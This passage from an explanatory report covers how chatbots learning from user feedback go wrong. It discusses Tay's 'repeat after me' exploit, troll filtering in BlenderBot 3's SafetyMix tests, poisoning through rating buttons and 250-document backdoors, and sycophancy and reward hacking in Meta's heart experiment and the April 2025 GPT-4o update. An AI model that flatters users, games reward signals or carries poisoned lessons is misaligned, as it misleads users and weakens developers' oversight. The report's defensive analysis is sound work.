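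Training on true outcomes also lowered that model's success rate, to 13 per cent. Nearly three quarters of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, on which small models succeed more often. Its airline score rose from 28 to 35 per cent, while its score on phone support, which it never practised, fell from 32 to 10 per cent. This is weak evidence that learning from lessons mostly from one kind of task narrows a model's skills, because each group had only three lives and no group went without training.

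Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to score lower on the day-14 exam. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Part of this correlation is circular, because a life that has already collapsed produces little except failures to learn from. When the lives trained on true outcomes were left out, the correlation weakened to −0.61.

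The first night is better evidence because every life started at about the same level. Of 20 lives that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that one had never learned anything.

Larger models may judge themselves better and be harmed less by a few bad lessons, but even the 32-billion-weight model that labelled the training reactions mistook about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks for approval. The comparisons were also imperfect, because the WebShop model got a second try after a failure with every judge except the true outcome. Kongsilp built the third reader after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included a near copy of the loafer customer's farewell, so its success in WebShop was not an independent test.

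### Limiting a lesson to the conditions it fits

Li and colleagues address a different error, which is learning a valid lesson too broadly. Their method, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate points and compares each with the original request. Let V(x) be all fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) those that also satisfy point c. SLIFT gives each point one of three labels:

- **Fix**, if V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer has to satisfy the point, as with a factual correction.
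- **Spec**, if only some valid answers satisfy it. For example, a user may ask for an explanation to use a kitchen analogy.
- **Null**, if the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

Two adapters then learn separately. The first changes how the model answers by default. It learns only from Fix points, using self-distillation, and a second term in its objective keeps the adapted model close to the original. The second adapter takes a new request and the first adapter's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change that suits the request. It learns to make these suggestions from Spec points, but receives no feedback when it makes them. Neither adapter learns from Null points.

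On the 15,000 examples from WildChat, the base model labelled 19 per cent of points Fix, 43 per cent Spec and 38 per cent Null. Training with SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's score for exact instructions from 82.6 to 86.4 and for general requests from 44.5 to 47.7, while its knowledge score barely changed. Nearly all the gain disappeared when the researchers sent both Fix and Spec points to the first adapter, with scores of 82.9 and 44.6. The instruction score fell further, to 72.2, when they left out the examples that taught the second adapter when to leave a draft alone.

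The labels can be wrong. A separate AI judge agreed with about 84 per cent of them on real conversations, and nobody asked the users what they had meant. The team also tested repeated updating for only two rounds, too few to show the kind of fading that Kongsilp found.

Their comparison of data sources also casts doubt on studies with simulated users. Another model judged whether each user's first reaction was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. It rated the feedback fully usable in 97.0 per cent of simulated cases but only 50.4 per cent of real ones.

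### From tasks to slang and norms

None of these studies trained a model on new slang or changing norms, so applying their results to either is an inference. The biggest difference is that slang and norms have no equivalent of the shop's scoring or the company's database. Kongsilp could count the failures among the lessons because the true outcomes were on record. A developer teaching a model slang could not do this, and might notice a bad batch of lessons only after the model's behaviour had changed.

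A user's reaction is probably a better substitute for the true outcome when the lesson concerns that user than when it concerns someone else. If someone says "call me Mx Taylor", that settles how to address them. But suppose a man asks for a birthday message to his niece, and the model writes that she has "rizz". He thanks the model and sends the message, and she finds it embarrassing. Like the customer who could not see the database, he approved the result before he could know whether it had worked. A user's approval is even weaker evidence about a norm that protects other people.

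A reaction reader, the model that interprets users' reactions, also needs current knowledge of language and norms. People in some groups soften a refusal until it sounds like thanks, and "I'm dead" can mean that a joke was very funny. Freezing the reader prevents the learning model from changing how its own behavior is judged, but it also gives the reader a training cut-off. As slang changes, the reader will misread more reactions unless the developer updates it and tests it with people from the groups concerned. The AI judges that overlooked good corrections might do even worse with words missing from their training data.

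The safest lessons are probably specific corrections, such as "slop here means bad AI content, not pig feed", backed by independent examples of people using the word that way. Most slang would count as Spec in SLIFT, because a good answer usually doesn't need it, so the model should learn the word along with when to use it. Norms are harder to classify. Whether every valid answer must avoid a reclaimed slur depends on whose standard defines "valid", and SLIFT's test takes that standard as given.

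If developers waited for clear evidence, the model would have few lessons to learn from, and most might come from the groups that use the product most. Kongsilp's results suggest, but do not prove, that both the scarcity and the imbalance could be harmful. To reduce these problems, developers could learn from what users do later. Kongsilp proposes using returned goods and cancelled bookings, which politeness does not distort. For slang, a developer could check whether people delete a word from a draft before sending it. That would provide more evidence about what users choose to say, but none about how other people receive their words.

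## Keeping hostile and careless users from teaching the model

A system that learns from users' reactions also learns from users who lie and users who click without reading. Feedback poisoning means giving such a system dishonest ratings or examples to change how it behaves. Careless users aren't trying to change the system, but their mistakes can do similar damage. Developers can filter out much of this bad feedback, but it is harder to do so without also removing feedback from honest people whose language the model can't yet interpret.

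### What Tay learned

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated an American teenager, on Twitter and two messaging apps. "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," the company promised, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*. Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

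Microsoft apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), two days after Tay's launch. It blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. In a passage quoted by CNN, the company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

The vulnerability was probably a command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the user said next. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, pieced together a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, began discussing Tay at 11 a.m. on launch day and baited it for hours without much method. At about 4.50 p.m. someone stumbled on the command, and five minutes later another user posted instructions for using it. Thomas guessed that the command was a fixed rule left over from early development,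 which Microsoft should have found and removed before the launch. He had no access to Tay's code and said he might be wrong.

If Thomas was right, the command involved no learning. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer took this view in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*. He said he had analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that the offensive ones were almost always dictated. Users then shared screenshots that left out the command, so the words looked like Tay's own. Kris Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, also told the Los Angeles Times that Tay had neither learned anything nor become racist. In the same article, Caroline Sinders, who worked on chatbots for another company, disagreed and called Tay "a really good example of machine learning" because it was learning from what people told it.

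Many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users had dictated, but some were not, according to a report by The Verge reproduced by Zeus News (2016). When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours, Tay both called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism. This suggests that it was recombining phrases from different people and had not learned one consistent view. Some of those phrases may have come from that day's users, and others from the public data Microsoft had used to build it. Microsoft had filtered that data, but CNN noted that the filtering did not seem to cover what Tay learned afterwards.

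Thomas at first wrote that the dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations. He withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. Microsoft, however, told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". Most of the worst tweets were probably dictated, and Tay probably learned something from its users, but outsiders could not measure how much. A chatbot can say appalling things in public without any lasting change to what it has learned, as Grok did in 2025.

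Exploring Possibility Space also quotes a developer whose chatbot clearly did learn from its users. It became casually racist a day or two after he switched it on, and he used his logs to trace this to one especially vitriolic person. He left it running, and months later it still made an occasional racist remark. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that developers should look at who is teaching a chatbot as well as what they say.

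### BlenderBot 3 and the SafetyMix tests

Meta tried to solve this problem in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot open to adults in the United States. Its paper, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), cited Tay as an example of what hostile users could do. Users could give each of the bot's messages a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, they could choose a reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot might ask what it should have said instead. A safety classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's messages and the bot's draft replies. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

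The bot's weights did not change while people talked to it. Meta planned to train it later on large batches of conversations, which left time to filter them first. Meta had good reason to want this data. In tests, training a smaller, older model on feedback from paid workers raised its share of good responses from 33 to 47 per cent.

The public was less reliable than paid workers. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had crowdworkers judge messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers rated 31 per cent of the messages as poor. About 13 per cent of all the messages were rude or inappropriate, and the rest of the poor ones had other faults, such as ignoring what the bot had said or making no sense.

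To measure the damage that such users could do, the team built a test called SafetyMix. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 examples labelled by users. The messages came from paid workers, but the researchers divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each. Half of these users were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls", whose labels the researchers changed to imitate different kinds of hostile or careless teaching. They tested the model on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The error rate gave equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent.

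The filters used cross-validation. The software split the training messages into several parts, held out one part at a time, trained on the rest and predicted the held-out labels. If a user's label disagreed with the prediction, the software flagged the message as suspicious. When trolls flipped 80 per cent of their labels, the error rate rose from 4 to 31 per cent. Removing every suspicious message reduced it to 19 per cent. Removing every message from users with too many suspicious messages reduced it only to 23 per cent, because this also discarded the trolls' correct labels. The best filter removed all messages from the worst users and only the suspicious messages from everyone else, which cut the error rate to 12 per cent.

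The table shows how this combined filter did against each kind of troll. The last column shows the error rate when the researchers removed all the mislabelled messages and no others, which only they could identify.

| Behaviour of the other half of users | No filter | Filter by user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything honestly | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Flip most labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
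| Flip most labels, on difficult messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Label carelessly, often at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Submit only subtle abuse, marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The filter worked well against careless users, who did less damage anyway because random labels are sometimes right. It failed against users who submitted only subtle abuse and marked it as safe. Subtle abuse contains no swear words, so detecting it depends on the meaning of the whole sentence. The helpers in this test had sent only ordinary messages, so the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. Ju and colleagues think this may partly explain the failure, and they consider this kind of hostile user realistic. The same weakness matters for new language, because a coded insult looks like harmless text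 if the model has not learned the term.

Even when the filter worked, it discarded a lot of good data. Against users who flipped most of their labels, it caught 83 per cent of the mislabelled messages, but only 54 per cent of what it removed was mislabelled. In a set of 200 messages with 80 false labels, the filter would remove about 123 messages, of which 66 would be mislabelled. The other 57 would be nearly half of the set's 120 correctly labelled messages.

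### Scoring a message by its author's record

Another of the filters gave each message a trust score that also took account of its author's other messages:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(U(x) \ x)

Here f(x) is the trust score of message x on its own, U(x) \ x is the set of the same author's other messages, and g is their average trust score. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the message itself gets. For f(x), the researchers used

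f(x) = y p + (1 − y)(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the user marked the message unsafe and 0 if they marked it safe, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. The trust score is therefore the probability that the model gives to the user's own label.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a message scores 0.6 on its own. If its author's other messages average 0.2, the combined score is 0.4. If they average 0.9, it is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would reject the message from the first author and accept it from the second.

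This method cut the error rate from 31 to 15 per cent against users who flipped most of their labels, and it did no harm when everyone was honest. Ju and colleagues also used it to look for poor messages among 527 from real BlenderBot 3 conversations, and it did better than judging each message separately. Those users had not labelled their messages, so the test did not involve false ratings.

A patient attacker could exploit the formula by building a good record. If the label's own score and the author's record have equal weight, a false label that scores 0.2 gets 0.55 when the author's other messages average 0.9. New users have no record, so a developer must either trust them without evidence or ignore them until they have one.

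The trolls in SafetyMix were also simpler than real ones: they followed fixed patterns and did not change tactics when a filter caught them. The researchers trained the model only once, so they could not tell whether errors would grow or correct themselves over repeated rounds. The researchers also expect trolls to behave differently in different places. When Tay failed, Microsoft's XiaoIce, a similar Chinese chatbot, had 40 million users and had caused no comparable scandal.

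### Poisoning a model through its rating buttons

SafetyMix trained a model to label messages, while a modern chatbot learns from ratings of its own answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) showed that users can teach a model falsehoods through these ratings, although the method seems safer because they can reward or punish only what the model has already said.

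The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the answers, but cannot write the answers or access the training system. Most earlier studies of poisoned ratings assumed the attacker controlled both the prompt and the answer. Here the attacker has to phrase requests so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes the true one, then approve the false answer and disapprove the true one. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model can become more likely to give the false answer to other people who ask an ordinary question.

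The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. In the main experiments, they trained it on 2,000 examples, of which 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest represented ordinary feedback. They used KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. Before the attack, it chose the false statement about the animal over the true one 5 per cent of the time. The attack raised this to 51 per cent, and a more effective version raised it to 65 per cent.

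The same method worked with false financial news, which the trained model chose in 81 per cent of cases. It also made the model favour code with a security flaw, which it chose over the secure version 53 per cent of the time and wrote in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended coding requests.

Learning about the invented animal hardly changed the model's general ability. The model scored around 60 per cent on a short exam covering many academic subjects, compared with about 63 before training. A developer who checked only standard benchmarks would probably miss the attack.

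The effect on facts was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers only 16 per cent of the time. The attack was also weaker with DPO, a method that trains the model on pairs of answers. The effect was 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones. The researchers call these results comparable to those with KTO, but they are far lower.

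Both models in the training experiments had only seven billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger commercial models. GPT-5 gave the attacker's chosen answer in 43 per cent of trials, which shows that the first step works on a stronger model. But Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings and could not test companies' private safeguards.

The researchers suggest that the attack worked better on code because the model already knew how to write the insecure version and only had to prefer it, whereas accepting an invented animal meant overriding what it knew. If that is right, norms may be easier to poison than vocabulary. A model has to learn a hoax word such as "plimsy" from nothing, but it already knows plenty of insults and only has to learn to treat one as acceptable. The researchers did not test this.

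### Why a small share can be enough

A small number of false ratings can mislead a model even when honest ratings far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues tested this with financial news. An unpoisoned model chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, that rose to 73 per cent. They suggest that the ordinary feedback did little to counteract the poisoned examples because it was mostly about other things.

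The best evidence on this comes from a different kind of attack, the backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Into each training set they put 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the trigger was followed by gibberish. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total.

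With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The attack with 250 documents was about equally effective on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

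The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to learning from users. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, while the number of poisoned examples mattered far more.

A percentage limit can therefore give false reassurance. If a developer collects ten million ratings and caps each group of linked accounts at 0.1 per cent of them, one group can still supply 10,000 ratings, and 250 would be only 0.0025 per cent. It would be safer to also count how many examples support each new lesson and check where they come from.

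New slang may be especially vulnerable because, like a trigger phrase, it rarely appears in the clean data. If 250 dishonest examples give a new word a false meaning, there may be few honest ones to contradict them, whereas an established word has many. This is an inference from the backdoor results, which concerned gibberish, language switching and harmful requests, and the number needed for slang could be quite different.

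Backdoors can also fade. One model studied by Souly and colleagues had a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text only. They did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that make a model helpful and safe, and earlier studies disagree about this.

### A real shift or a campaign?

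In SafetyMix, every message had a correct label, and the filter had to find the users who had given a different one. When a norm is changing, people disagree about which label is correct. If thousands of people suddenly start objecting to a word, or defending one, their messages may look the same whether they mean it or are taking part in a hoax. None of these experiments tested whether a filter could tell sincere users from hoaxers.

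The speed of a change in usage is a poor guide to whether it is real. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* both decided to capitalize "Black" when it refers to people. Many other publications did the same within weeks. This was a real change, even though it was sudden and campaigners had openly asked for it for years.

A hoax can also become true. In 2017, 4chan users ran a campaign to convince people that the "OK" hand gesture was a white supremacist symbol. Some white supremacists then began using it sincerely, and in 2019 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that tracks antisemitism and extremism, added it to its database of hate symbols. A model that ignored the claim in 2017 would have been right, but if it still ignored the claim in 2019, it would have missed a meaning the gesture sometimes had.

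Organization is a poor guide too, because honest movements also recruit supporters and ask them to speak up together. Deception is a better reason to reject a campaign. Its members may pretend to be independent of each other, falsely claim to belong to a group, or say they use a word when they don't. Observers can easily miss this. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* points out that many stories about Tay treated a small group's deliberate campaign as a reflection of how people talk online. Developers have to look for indirect signs of deception, and each of these signs can also count against honest minorities.

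**Account history** is the only one of these signs with direct experimental support, which comes from SafetyMix. An account that has given sensible feedback for two years is more believable than one of 300 new accounts created on the same day. But people who fear harassment or arrest often have good reasons to use new or temporary accounts, and keeping long records of what they say can put them at risk.

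A more basic problem is that the scoring formula measures trust by agreement with the model. Suppose a gay user labels ten posts as safe. Six are ordinary, and the model gives each a 0.9 probability of being safe. The other four use a reclaimed slur affectionately, and the model gives each only 0.1. For any one of those four, the user's other nine posts average about 0.63, so weighting the post's own probability and that average equally gives a score of about 0.37. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all four labels, which are the corrections the model needs, and keep only the six that add nothing new. It cannot reliably distinguish this user from a troll who submits abuse and marks it as safe.

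**Use across unconnected groups** is harder to fake than use within one group. If 500 accounts use "plimsy" but nearly all of them belong to one forum, the developer has closer to one piece of evidence than 500. Independent use among nurses in Leeds, students in Lagos and players of several different games is more convincing. An attacker can imitate this, but would need believable accounts in many places.

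Requiring a new usage to spread widely before the model learns it puts minority groups at a disadvantage, because their language is usually concentrated among their own members. Deaf people, members of a small religion or speakers of a regional dialect may all know each other through the same few organizations and websites. Under a strict test of spread, the model would learn their words only after outsiders had picked them up, perhaps with a different meaning. A fairer test would measure spread within the group, for example across ages and towns. The model could then learn the usage as belonging to that group. But the developer would need to know who belongs to it, which many people would rather not tell a chatbot company.

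**Persistence** is the easiest sign to check. Many hoaxes fade once their organizers get bored, so a developer can wait three months and see whether people still use the word. But waiting does not stop a determined group, and a hoax can become real during the delay, as the "OK" gesture did. Spreading false examples over a longer period may not weaken them much either. Souly and colleagues found that a given number of poisoned examples worked no worse when spread thinly through the training data than when packed together.

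Waiting also delays real changes, which mostly harms minorities because the model already handles most of the majority's language. If a group has just rejected an old name for itself, the model will keep using that name for three more months.

Combining the signs should reduce mistakes, but real changes could still make up most of what a filter rejects. Suppose 90 out of 100 sudden changes are real and 10 are campaigns. A filter that catches 80 per cent of campaigns and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of real changes will reject 8 campaigns and 18 real changes. If those 18 come mainly from small groups, the overall error rate won't show the harm to those groups. Developers should measure how often their filters reject honest feedback from particular groups, using volunteers who say which groups they belong to.

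The evidence required should also depend on what the model would do with the lesson. A model can safely learn that some people say a gesture is a hate symbol while others call the claim a hoax. It needs better evidence before it treats everyone who makes the gesture as a racist. Until there is such evidence, the developer can keep the claim in the model's context, as with any new word.

People could settle some of the cases that software cannot. Ju and colleagues mention that Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism themselves, and suggest that a chatbot's committed users might handle trolls the same way, but they did not test the idea. For a disputed norm, the reviewers would need to include members of the group concerned, and the developer would have to pay them, protect them from harassment and accept that they may disagree.

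## How training for user approval changes a model's behaviour

Honest users sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them or unfair to someone else, so a developer can filter out every hostile and careless rating and still train a model badly. The damage depends on how much weight the developer gives user approval compared with everything else it rewards.

### Adding up the rewards

Developers usually train a model on several reward signals at once, such as scores for accuracy, safety and user approval. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

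R = w₁ × quality + w₂ × approval

The developer chooses w₁ and w₂, which are separate from the weights inside the model. Suppose reply A politely corrects a user's mistake and scores 0.7 for quality and 0.4 for approval. Reply B glosses over the mistake and scores 0.6 for quality and 0.8 for approval. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.2, A has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.76. If the weight on approval rises to 0.3, B has the higher total, 0.84 to 0.82. They tie when the weight on approval is 0.25, because B's extra 0.4 in approval then adds 0.1 to its total, offsetting the 0.1 it loses in quality. B also scores higher if the developer keeps the weight on approval at 0.2 but lowers the weight on quality below 0.8.

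A model's total reward can rise even when some parts of it do not. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), models quickly learned to earn the rewards for correct format and syntax. These rewards accounted for most of the increase in the total, while the reward for working code stayed the smallest and least stable part.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect if training pursues it hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which the probability of reply y after training is

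p_after(y) = p_before(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reply's reward, β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 0.2 higher than the reward for correcting the user. After training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time if β is 5, and 65 per cent if β is 10. But a model that agreed only once in a thousand times before training would still agree less than 1 per cent of the time if β is 10. Training for approval therefore does most damage where the model was already unsure, which probably includes many questions about new words and changing norms.

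### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment Meta ran on users of its Meta AI chatbot. Users could attach a heart to a reply, and did so for about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a model on a million past examples to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. It trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, changing only the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

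| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because people tend to send a heart when they end a conversation. Past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies to a user who was still typing. This is reward hacking, because the model copied a feature of messages people liked without doing what made people like them.

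The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The team relied on the separate safety reward to offset this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any loss of quality. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. In the example above, a minimum quality score of 0.65 would rule out reply B however much users liked it.

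### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update meant to improve the model's personality. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

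The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had good reason to want this signal, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

The model did well in most tests before launch, including OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that the winning version was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

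Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, so it had to weigh these opinions against good scores and happy users. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

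The company reversed the update within days:

- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April.** It began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems along the way.
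- **Tuesday 29 April.** Free users had the earlier version by morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The Decoder also cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that fine-tuning puts sycophancy into the model's weights, so changing the prompt cannot simply turn it off. That would explain why OpenAI replaced the model even after its new prompt had helped.

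But the version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although such cases cannot show how much any one update contributed.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

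OpenAI knew which changes it had made in the update. It also established that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, that its launch tests had not measured sycophancy, and that it had released the model despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI was less sure how the training had caused the fault. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The *New York Times* reported more definitely that OpenAI's teams found training had given too much weight to conversations users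 liked. The direct way to find the cause would have been to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions this.

To see how harmless-looking changes could combine in this way, suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.1, and two separate changes each have the same effect as adding another 0.1. With either change alone, the weight is 0.2, and the reply that corrects the user still scores higher than the flattering one. With both, the weight is 0.3, and the flattering reply scores higher. A developer who tested the changes separately would see no problem with either.

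The first remedy OpenAI promised was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may not be enough, since users also came back to HH more often. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. In October, ChatGPT's head told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

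### Do people generally reward agreement?

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude are consistent with OpenAI's experience. *Who's in Charge?* examined rated conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, made moral judgements for them or taken over personal decisions. A higher share of these conversations than average received a thumbs up. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and showed signs of regretting it. It stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false.

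The same study tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences and to be helpful, honest and harmless. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, and the preference model chose the best. Its choices did not make this kind of harmful answer much more or less common. The extra training goals may have removed some of the bias in raw ratings, but they did not make the preference model effective at guarding against these answers.

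*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found a weaker bias towards agreement in three public collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid workers, 8.6 in votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Much of this difference came from cases in which the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

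These results weaken the idea that people simply like flattery, but they are less reassuring about models that learn from users. When someone made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own questions, as a deployed chatbot's users do. Shapira and colleagues also calculate that hard training can turn even a small average advantage into a large change in behaviour.

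AI judges can add to the bias, so replacing users with them would not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges told either to emphasize or to play down values such as empathy and social harmony. They chose values likely to favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the models whose judges emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those whose judges played them down.

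### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the coding assistant mentioned earlier, uses live feedback much faster than most. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that developers of coding agents still mostly extract feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training. Cursor instead updates Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

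1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, and its software records how they respond to the model's work.
2. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to change all of the model's weights, and updates them.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability.
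5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts collecting data again.

The speed matters because of how this kind of training works. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it for an earlier Cursor model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The training estimates which change to the weights will raise the average reward, J, using the formula

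∇J = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log p(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and p is the probability the model gave that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights, and E for an average over the model's own actions. After an update the model acts differently, so the old data no longer gives the right average. Training on old data can also push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to collect data for the next update.

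Tab's reward also shows how a developer can use weights to set the minimum chance of acceptance at which a model shows a suggestion. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximises its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. After training with a more complicated reward, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

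In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses were 10.3 per cent faster. These figures show an improvement, but Cursor does not give the underlying rates or sample sizes needed to judge how much it mattered to a typical user.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

With Tab, Cursor deliberately gave silence a score of zero. Composer's training accidentally offered two similar ways to avoid a bad score.

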